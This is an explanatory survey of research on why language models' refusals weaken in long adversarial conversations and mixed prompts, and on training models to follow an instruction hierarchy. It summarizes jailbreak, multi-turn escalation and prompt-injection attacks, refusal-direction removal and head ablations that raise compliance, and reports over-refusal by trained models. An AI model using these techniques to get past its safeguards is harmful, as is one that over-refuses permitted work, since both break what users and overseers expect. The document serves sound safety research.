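Models' replies can become less safe in much longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models, each against a persistent user played by another copy of the same model. The user pursued one of two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and the other about weapons. The share of safe replies started at 85% to 100%, fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and was between 15% and 44% by the 51st. Google's Gemma 4 26B had the lowest final share and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the highest, though on different requests.

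These are rates for each position in the conversation, not the chance of at least one failure so far, so a growing number of attempts cannot explain the fall. Blunter requests cannot fully explain it either, because the judge rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversations, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concession makes further concessions more likely. They also point out that a user can pursue a harmful aim through a harmless-looking message that refers back to earlier turns.

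Salmani and Lewis's results seem to contradict *SoK*, where repeating a request added little. But the conversations in *SoK* were much shorter, and its repeated requests changed only slightly, whereas Salmani and Lewis's simulated user could respond to the assistant. The measures also differ, since a reply can be unsafe without fulfilling the original request.

The study covers only two requests, and all its scores depend on Llama Guard. A different version of Llama Guard was unreliable on some models in *MultiBreak*. The study is still good evidence that a safe first reply doesn't guarantee safe later ones, but it is weak evidence about how often current leading models fail.

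### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025). *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news report on the post and on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, quotes the company as saying that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

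OpenAI was describing its own product and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault. But the quoted passage doesn't give a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem begins. The experiments above cannot provide those figures either, because their simulated users kept pushing for a forbidden reply. An ordinary user may talk for hours without doing so, or may return to a dangerous subject without meaning to test the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further work on recognizing risk that emerges over time.

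Models may lose safeguards in a similar way to how they stop following format rules as a chat goes on, but the remedy is less simple. Unlike a format rule, which applies to every reply in the same way, a safeguard must be applied in light of what the user has revealed, so the same message may call for a different reply later in the conversation.

Paying more attention to the history can also lead to over-refusal. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method that reduced the rate of harmful replies in escalating conversations from 52.5% to 15%. The trained model refused when the conversation began to shift towards a harmful aim, and kept refusing as the requests escalated. That is the right response to a persistent attacker, but the results do not show how the model would respond if a student asked for a forbidden answer and then asked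 a legitimate question about the same exercise.

None of the studies described here measures how a model responds when a user switches abruptly from an unrelated subject, or goes back to a harmless request after a refusal. Both would be easy to test with the tutor. Researchers could ask for the final answer in a new conversation and again, in the same words, after ten messages about the French Revolution. If the tutor gives the answer only after those messages, the change of subject has weakened its refusal. Researchers could also ask what factoring means, once in a new conversation and once after the tutor has refused to solve the exercise. If it explains factoring only in the new conversation, the earlier refusal has made it too cautious.

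## Why mixed and shifting prompts weaken refusal

Researchers often explain these failures by dilution. On this account, a model refuses when something forbidden stands out in its input, and harmless text makes it stand out less. The explanation is an argument with three premises:

1. Refusal depends on how strongly the forbidden part registers inside the model.
2. Harmless text around the forbidden part lowers that signal.
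3. The lower signal makes the model comply.

The first two premises could be true and the third false if the signal fell but the model complied for some other reason. Testing the premises requires looking inside the model, which researchers have mostly done by measuring attention and a "refusal direction".

### How attention could dilute a request

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value is the information passed on. To update a token, the model compares its query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a score s. It then turns the scores into weights:

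weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over every token j).

Finally, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. A model does this in parallel in many units called attention heads, and repeats the process in every layer.

The weights always add up to 1, so when some text gains weight, the rest loses it. Suppose the tutor's forbidden exercise is ten tokens long, and one head gives each of them a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0. With 90 other tokens, the exercise gets 45% of that head's attention. With 990, it gets 7%. But if the head scores the exercise's tokens at 8, their share only falls from 99.7% to 97%. How much a longer prompt dilutes attention to the forbidden text therefore depends on how much higher the heads score that text than everything else.

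### The refusal direction

The activations at a token are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call that direction r. The refusal signal R for a prompt with activations h is the projection of h onto r:

R = h · r = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + …

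Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, but two are enough for an example. If activations average (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A forbidden request with activations (4, 3) then has a signal of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Suppose that harmless tasks around it move the activations to (6, −1). The signal falls to 2.8, although the activations are larger overall. A move to (0, 6) would leave the signal at 4.8, because changes at right angles to r don't affect the projection.

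### Does refusal depend on how strongly the request registers?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), which summarizes this work, also describes later evidence that models carry two separable signals, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether the model will refuse.

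A model can register a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. Disguising the request as code suppressed both signals. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewording the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though its refusal signal was active when it finished processing the prompt.

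The signal's location also seems to matter. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the refusal signal stayed substantial in the middle layers of two Llama models even when attacks succeeded. The attacks instead suppressed a set of attention heads in the early layers. Intervening on eight of these heads raised compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. The analysis used only the 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attacked prompts that turned a refusal into compliance, so it describes unusual successes.

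A single direction may also be too simple a measure. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, incomplete and impossible requests. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. But removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on incomplete or unsupported requests. A tutor withholds an answer because of a school rule, not because the answer is dangerous, so a direction taken from dangerous requests might measure its refusals poorly.

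The first premise is therefore only partly right. Refusal depends on internal signals that researchers can find and change, but a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still comply.

### Does harmless text lower the signal?

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention four open models paid to a harmful request just before they began to answer. They defined

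attention rate = attention to the request with other text around it / attention to the request alone.

In one test, an automated attack gradually adjusted 60 tokens of added text. On Gemma 2 9B, the unadjusted tokens reduced attention to the request by only about a fifth, to a median of about 0.8 of its original level. By the end of the attack, the median had fallen to about 0.3. The amount of text stayed the same, so most of that fall must have come from changes in its content. The study is good evidence that attacks draw attention away from a request, but weaker evidence that ordinary tasks would do so.

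Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested the effect of harmless text directly in *LongGuard*, but on safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, rather than on chat models. They placed a short unsafe passage in Wikipedia text and, as a control, repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the same length. Across 15 classifier configurations, the share of unsafe passages caught fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. With the repeated passage, it fell only from 85% to 68%, so harmless text lowered detection much more than length alone.

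Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six classifiers and found that attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew 128-fold. This drop was much smaller than if attention had been split evenly among tokens, but detection still collapsed in most of the classifiers. It fell by 86 points in WildGuard but by only 15 in a classifier based on gpt-oss.

The closest evidence from a leading company's model suggests that the signal can survive in very long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over every token missed 14% of short harmful prompts but 99% of harmful requests in very long ones. Several probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed at most 2% of the long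 ones. Some of these also flagged many harmless long prompts, but the best balanced one missed only 1.7% of the harmful long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless ones. Averaging had therefore hidden a signal that was still present in the activations. The study did not test whether Gemini's own refusals depend more on the average across tokens or on the strongest ones, so it does not show whether dilution weakens them.

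Results for conversations are also mixed. When *ALTSTEER* put one harmless, related exchange before a harmful request, the share of requests with a refusal signal strong enough to trigger its safety method barely fell, from 93.0% to 89.5%. But in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), one attack cut Llama 3 8B's refusal signal from 2.35 to 0.13 after one exchange and to about zero after three, though two other attacks left it clearly positive. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal signal also weakened in the open reasoning model Qwen3-14B as its harmless reasoning grew longer.

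Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five escalating conversations on Llama 3 8B and a version hardened against attacks. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier exchanges the model received before it. A classifier trained on single exchanges labelled the activations for each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. As the model received more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer tokens harmful, and the first added exchange usually made the biggest difference. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same result, which fits the evidence that attacks written as conversations often also work as single messages.

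*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* found that, in three models of similar size, harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as the attacks progressed. This is compatible with the result from Bullwinkel and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer with a classifier trained only on single exchanges. The newer study examined the end of the user's message, and its clearest results came from directions derived from conversations. Activations could move into a region that a single-exchange classifier treats as harmless and still be easy for a classifier trained on conversations to recognize as harmful. The separation may also grow simply because later messages are more explicit, a possibility acknowledged in the newer study.

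Harmless text can weaken the signal, at least when the input is long and a classifier averages over it. There is much less evidence that a few short tasks would do the same.

### Does a weaker signal cause compliance?

The wording of a prompt could both lower the signal and produce a compliant answer, without one causing the other. A better test keeps the prompt fixed and strengthens the signal. Chen and colleagues increased attention to the unsafe passage up to eightfold in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. The classifiers caught 6.4 percentage points more unsafe passages, while the same change to random heads did not help. Removing the surrounding text raised the share caught from 48% to 70%. Attention in those heads therefore affects detection, but it explains only part of why the surrounding text causes classifiers to miss unsafe passages.

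Hu and colleagues tried something similar on chat models by sharpening attention so that each head focused on fewer tokens, and attacks succeeded less often. They point out two possible explanations. The model might focus on the harmful request and refuse it, as the dilution account predicts. Or it might focus on the surrounding text and miss the request entirely, in which case less attention to the request would make the model safer.

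Attention weights are an imperfect guide to which tokens affect the output. A token can receive half of a head's attention weight and contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. Earlier layers may also have copied information about the request into other tokens, where later layers can use it without attending to the request itself.

Dilution also predicts a gradual decline in refusal, but some models show a sudden one. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and ran it on the reasoning that models write before they answer. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling a small set of attention heads that worked against refusal brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short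 made the drop smaller, so length may still contribute, but the suddenness of the drop suggests that something actively suppresses the refusal signal at the end.

*HARC* also suggests that signal strength alone doesn't explain why refusal fails, and that some failures may come from a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rose together, which cut average attack success by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B without increasing over-refusal. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the gain.

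### Rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with dilution. More than one may be true, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Dilution | More harmless text weakens refusal steadily, even in a familiar format |
| Gaps in safety training | An unfamiliar format weakens refusal even with no added text |
| Early commitment | With the prompt fixed, the first words of the answer largely settle the outcome |
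| Narrow harm signal | The model judges a request wrong when asked about it, but complies with it |
| Unrecognized aim | The model can't say what the user is trying to get, and refuses once the aim is stated |

**Gaps in safety training.** Refusal may weaken because safety training consists mostly of short, single, openly worded requests and does not generalize well to other kinds of prompts, a failure Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested an unusual kind of prompt, which another program converts into a compact code before the model receives it. Llama 2 7B refused 99% of one set of harmful requests as normal text and 77% in compressed form. Dilution cannot explain the drop because no harmless text was added, but compression may have lost some detail from the requests.

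If gaps in training are the cause, broader training should help. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained models that handle images and text on dialogues of up to ten turns, and reports large safety gains on multi-turn tests. In a cleaner comparison from the Gemini study, one type of probe missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts when Kramár and colleagues trained it on short prompts, and 1.3% when they included long ones. This also shows how two of the explanations could fit together. Dilution may cause the failure in a long prompt, and the model never learned to score forbidden text highly enough to prevent dilution, perhaps because it lacked long training examples.

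**Early commitment.** A model may settle on refusing or complying near the start of its answer and rarely switch afterward. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue as it began. Once an answer opens with an apology, even a model without safety training can predict much of the refusal that follows, so training on the later words changes the model little.

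In standard training on example answers, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is 0.9 when p = 0.1 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. Safety training therefore mostly changes the first few words. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that p approaches 1 later in the answer, but in their measurements on two Llama models it levelled off at around 0.5. The gradient there would still be 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof. Lyu and colleagues also found that a refusal can turn into forbidden text partway through, so the opening is not the only weak point.

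*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that the harm signal in small models was just as strong for requests they answered as for requests they refused, and that restoring the signal helped only in the first half of the answer. Similarly, Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often returned while a model was writing a harmful answer, too late to stop it.

Early commitment would apply naturally to the worksheet, because a tutor that works through the list in order has written six helpful answers by the time it reaches item seven. If those answers commit it to continuing, it should withhold the seventh answer more often when told to deal with that item first. If dilution is the cause, the new order should change little, because the prompt is almost the same. Early commitment also fits the gap that *SoK* found between repetition and escalation.

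Reasoning models complicate this account because the reasoning they write before answering can affect whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more than answers that shared only a prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. On prompts that produced an especially mixed set of refusals and compliant answers, the first sentence of reasoning often determined the result for a small DeepSeek model, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually.

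Refusal may depend on only part of the moral information a model represents. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the open model OLMo-3 7B's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral information changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information.

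A model like this could label a request as wrong and still fulfil it. The result may not hold across models. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on broader moral information, the evidence for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive, and gpt-oss-20b relied on harm, but its reasoning could override a refusal. This explanation also does little to explain why adding harmless tasks should matter, unless they weaken the specific signal that refusal depends on.

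A model may sometimes comply because it doesn't recognize what the user wants. This can only apply to split requests and gradual pivots, since a buried request states its aim in full. Even for split requests, it's probably not the main cause, since the models that Fu and colleagues tested could usually put the pieces together. In conversations, recognizing the aim sooner seems to help. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* reports a harmful-reply rate of 15% for the training method that led models to refuse as the conversation turned harmful, compared with 22.5% and 32.5% for two other safety methods.

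Dilution is a reasonable explanation for why harmful text goes unnoticed in a very long document. It doesn't explain the ten-item worksheet well, because the worksheet adds perhaps a few hundred tokens, and most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested kept refusing an explicit request amid 64,000 tokens. Gaps in training and early commitment look more plausible for short lists and escalating conversations, though this is still a guess for lists because none of these internal studies used a prompt with several separate tasks.

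### Small models and frontier models

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, so most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues extended their analysis and training to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, which suggests that the two signals may not be limited to small models. The Gemini study is the only one here on a leading company's own model, and it measured how well probes detect harmful requests but did not examine why Gemini refuses them.

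Whether a model reasons before answering may matter more than its size. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from four open reasoning models, harmful compliance rose, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. The models' scores on harmless reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30%, which suggests that the direction was also involved in other abilities. The leading models now reason before they answer, so the idea that one direction controls refusal is probably least accurate for the models that people use most.

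## Whether a priority rule can be trained into a model

A language model tutor that withholds the answer in every test may have learned to put a school's rule above a student's request, or it may have learned to refuse whenever anyone asks for a solution. Its replies would be the same in both cases until a school's system message allowed solutions, when a tutor that had learned only to refuse would still withhold them.

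A *stable priority rule* picks the same winner when a prompt changes in any way that leaves the ranks of its instructions alone. Seven things can change:

- the position of the instructions in the prompt
- their wording
- their language
- the distance between them
- their subject matter
- the number of ranks
- the effort an adversary puts into breaking the rule

Write W(x) for the source that wins in prompt x. For any change t on the list, stability means

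W(t(x)) = W(x).

The winner must also change when the ranks do. Without this second requirement, a tutor that refused every request would count as perfectly stable.

An adversary combines the other six changes and keeps whatever works. A model that follows the priority rule on 99% of variants looks stable on average, but a persistent attacker will probably find one where it fails.

### The 2024 method

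In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they used a method they called context synthesis. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different priority levels. The model learned to give the reply it would have given to the whole request.

Context ignorance trains a model to handle incompatible instructions by replying as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Suppose the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to say hello. The target reply lists the verbs, including those in that instruction.

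The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of training, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and instructions planted in the output of tools other than a web browser. Resistance to these attacks still rose by up to 34%, compared with up to 63% across the main tests, and the researchers concluded that the model had internalized the hierarchy. Training also worked far better than writing the ranking into the system message. However, the trained model refused some requests it should have answered, mainly harmless questions about the system message and permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

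These tests changed the wording and subject matter of the conflicts, but did not show what the model used to prioritize one instruction over another.

### Two shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that hostile instructions usually appear only in the user's text, in both training and testing. A model can therefore score well by recognizing hostile phrasing, without using the role.

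They checked this on a GPT-3.5 model they trained on data built with the 2024 recipe. Each system message set a limit, such as not recommending particular investments, and the user asked for something the limit ruled out. Another line, placed either in the user message or at the end of the system message, cancelled the limit. The model should ignore that line in the user message but obey it in the system message, which has the highest rank.

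The original model refused 100% of requests when the line was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The original model handled the roles poorly, but it did respond to them differently, and training almost removed that difference. The result comes from a reconstruction of the recipe, so it does not show that OpenAI's own model had the same fault.

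Wang and colleagues then removed all attacks from the training data. They wrote about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either material to process or a request. In one, the system message asked the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality. They trained Llama 3 8B on these examples and tested it with attacks from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games in which players try to trick a model that guards a password.

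| Attacks resisted | Before training | After training | With swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

Despite the apparent progress in the second column, the model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, as instructions wherever they appeared, rather than to rely on roles. It would obey a user's grammar check instead of the task in the system message. The researchers tested for this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. A model that relied on roles should then have treated the old system instruction as mere text, but the model's replies hardly changed.

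Adding swapped examples to the training data removed much of this shortcut, as the last column shows, but the model then relied on another, giving priority to the start of the text whatever its role. When the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction, resistance to one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the instruction. Blank filler text also weakened the model's resistance, as did changing only the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's position. Many real system messages open with general sentences, so this would matter in ordinary use.

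More varied examples helped with this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expected such patching never to end. They instead leave a gap in the position IDs between the two messages. If the last system token is number 8 and the gap is 512, the first user token becomes number 521 instead of 9. Trained this way on the original examples, Llama resisted 62% of the TensorTrust extraction attacks, up from 33%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B resisted 92%, up from 70%. Resistance to hijacking rose by only 4 points for Llama and 13 for Gemma, and Llama did slightly worse on one Gandalf set. Both models also handled text inserted before the main instruction better.

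The experiment covers only prompts with two parts, in which the user's text is always material to process. A real tutor must follow most of what students ask, and its conversations switch between sources many times.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset for reinforcement learning, in March 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each reply and becomes more likely to give replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI lists three ways this can go wrong when teaching a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are hard to carry out. If another model scores the replies, it may score them wrongly. The model in training may also learn a shortcut to high scores, such as refusing everything.

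Guo and colleagues define the right outcome by working down from the top rank, much as in the corrected formula for the active set. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that the i-th role's instructions allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is left, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The training applies this idea in four steps:

1. A language model drafts a task with a higher-ranked instruction, a blank for the lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks replies. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if its program correctly sorted sample replies into passes and failures, and then reviewed the tasks by hand.
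2. An attacker, a second model without safety guardrails, fills the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training, sees the result and revises the message until it stops or its budget runs out.
3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times, the program scores each reply, and the model's parameters shift towards the replies that passed.
4. Ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, go into the mix to protect the model's other abilities.

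The program checks only the higher-ranked instruction, so its verdict stays valid whatever the attacker writes.

OpenAI's simplest example is a rule to answer only "Yes" or "No". Suppose the lower-ranked message is a request to say whether 51 is prime and explain why.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| No | 1 |
| No, because 51 = 3 × 17 | 0 |
| I can't help with that | 0 |
| Yes | 1 |

The last reply gets the number wrong but follows the rule, so a program that checks only the rule gives it full marks. This is one reason to include ordinary tasks.

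A common version of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.5, from each reply's reward. Training then makes the first and last replies more likely and the other two less likely. If all four replies had passed, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so the attacker has to find harder messages as the model improves.

Some tasks exist only to prevent over-refusal. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing. The attacker rewrites the harmless request to sound forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of leaving these tasks out.

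| Average score | All tasks | Without the over-refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the intended order | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness | 77.3% | 61.3% |

A test made up only of attacks would have favoured the second version, which is much less useful.

Training on IH-Challenge raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in tool output, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Science and maths scores barely moved, but in head-to-head comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model, the chat win rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66 and a score for style that users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call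 these regressions slight, though they could matter to a company that sells a chat product.

Training on simple format rules and secret PINs improved behaviour on different subjects. On OpenAI's wider set of conflicts, compliance with the higher-ranked message rose from 84% to 95% when system and user messages conflicted, and from 83% to 95% when developer and user messages did. It stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted, though a model that had learned "the higher rank wins" as a general rule should have improved there too. The scoring may partly explain this result, since a language model judged the test. Guo and colleagues give two examples of such a judge making mistakes, both in cases where a developer message contradicted a system message.

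### Marking every token with its source

In an ordinary chat format, only the few marker tokens around a message carry its role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, attach the role to every token. A model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adds a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its source.

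The sources are system, user, outside data and the model's own output. Suppose the word "translate" is represented by the numbers (0.3, 0.5), the system source by (0.1, 0) and the data source by (0, −0.2). Adding the source's numbers to the word's gives (0.4, 0.5) when the word comes from the system message and (0.3, 0.3) when it comes from a web page. The page's author cannot change this, because the application assigns the source. In Llama 3 8B, four sources add only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers to a model with eight billion.

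Wu and colleagues' most useful test of stability varies the position of an attack. They trained Llama 2 13B to ignore instructions planted in a document, then tested it with the planted text at the end of the document, as in training, and with planted text at both the beginning and the end. With specially made markers, average resistance fell from 99% in the first case to 83% in the second. Adding source embeddings made the model less dependent on position, but resistance still fell from almost 100% to 90%.

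The method also improved resistance to harmful requests in most settings, even though the training data contained none. Its effect on over-refusal varied by training set. With one, the model answered about 10% more harmless requests, and with two others, slightly fewer. These scores shouldn't be read too literally, since the model that best protected its system message did so partly because it was poor at following instructions. When an attack fooled it, it sometimes leaked only part of the message.

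Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited robustness to adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. They also did not try the role swap, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a test of this method.

### Reasoning about rank first

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, train a model to consider how the system and user instructions relate before it answers. They took 7,192 instruction-following tasks that a program could check and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to create a conflict. In one conflicting pair, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. Each training example had one system message and one user message, and none concerned safety.

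The table shows scores on IHEval's conflicts, the benchmark on which GPT-4o managed 70%.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Told to consider the ranking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71% | 91% | 93% |

The newest and largest model gained 20 points from a short reminder and under two from training. It seems to have already been able to rank instructions, but often didn't do so without the reminder.

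Qwen3-8B's results were uneven outside the training distribution. Compared with the reminder alone, training raised its score on conflicts in longer conversations from 41% to 85%. On conflicts involving tool output, a source absent from the training data, the score rose only from 33% to 39%. With safety rules in the system message, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 64% to 41%, and the model still answered 98% of the matching harmless requests. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model, became much more helpful after training but also more vulnerable to instructions that tried to override the system message.

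When Qwen3-14B was trained without the reasoning, it learned to refuse even harmless requests, answering only 13% of them. Its jailbreak success rate was 0.15%, the lowest of any version.

Zheng and colleagues did not test automated attacks. Guo and colleagues also criticize the dataset for including inherently hard tasks, encouraging over-refusal, and using conflicts that do not adapt to the model.

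### Conflicts between goals

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide instructions into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or a similar dataset from Nvidia, and built 9,544 such conflicts.

In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside text tags. The user message asks the model to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The preferred reply is the user's sentence inside tags, and the rejected reply is the system's sentence with its case swapped. If Tₛ and Tᵤ are the operations that the system message s and user message u ask for,

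preferred reply = Tₛ(u), and rejected reply = Tᵤ(s).

A program produces both replies, so neither needs a judge. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Chen and colleagues paired the instructions in both orders, so the same instruction could be in the system message in one example and the user message in another. This prevents the first shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can no longer infer an instruction's priority from the type of task. A model could still use the second shortcut and infer priority from position, since the system message still comes first.

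The researchers tested the trained models on IHEval, IH-Benchmark, XIH-Bench and a set of application rules called RuLES, which together cover six languages, tool output and realistic tasks, none of which resemble case-swapping. The share of normal performance that the models kept during a conflict rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In one case, a retrieved page contained an instruction to run an installation command. Qwen tried to run the command before training, but after training it summarized the page and asked before running the command. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

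Adding the new examples to 6,306 from Nvidia's dataset improved results by 18.0 and 10.5 points over Nvidia's examples alone. This is weaker evidence that training on the new kind of conflict helps, because the combined set was also two and a half times as large. Some scores in that comparison exceeded 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They did not test attacks optimized against their models.

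### A penalty that grows with rank

The methods so far treat every wrong choice as equally bad. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) require a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank. Their five ranks, numbered from 0, are platform policy, developer, settings for an individual user, user message, and data or tool output.

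Suppose rank i should win and a lower rank j challenges it. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ the probability from a frozen earlier copy. Training has raised the preferred reply relative to the rejected one by

Δ = log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)).

The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ(i, j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

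Ordinary DPO has δ = 0. Bolliger and Jäger try two margins for k ranks:

- **linear:** δ = α(j − i)
- **bilateral:** δ = α(j − i)(k − 1 − i)

The bilateral margin also grows with the importance of the rank being challenged. With the paper's α of 0.3, the margin is 4.8 when tool output challenges platform policy (0.3 × 4 × 4) and 0.3 when it challenges the user (0.3 × 1 × 1). At βΔ = 1, the loss is 3.82 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so the first case influences training much more.

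They trained Llama 3.1 8B with special markers for each rank and, in most versions, with source embeddings like those of Wu and colleagues.

| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts as plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
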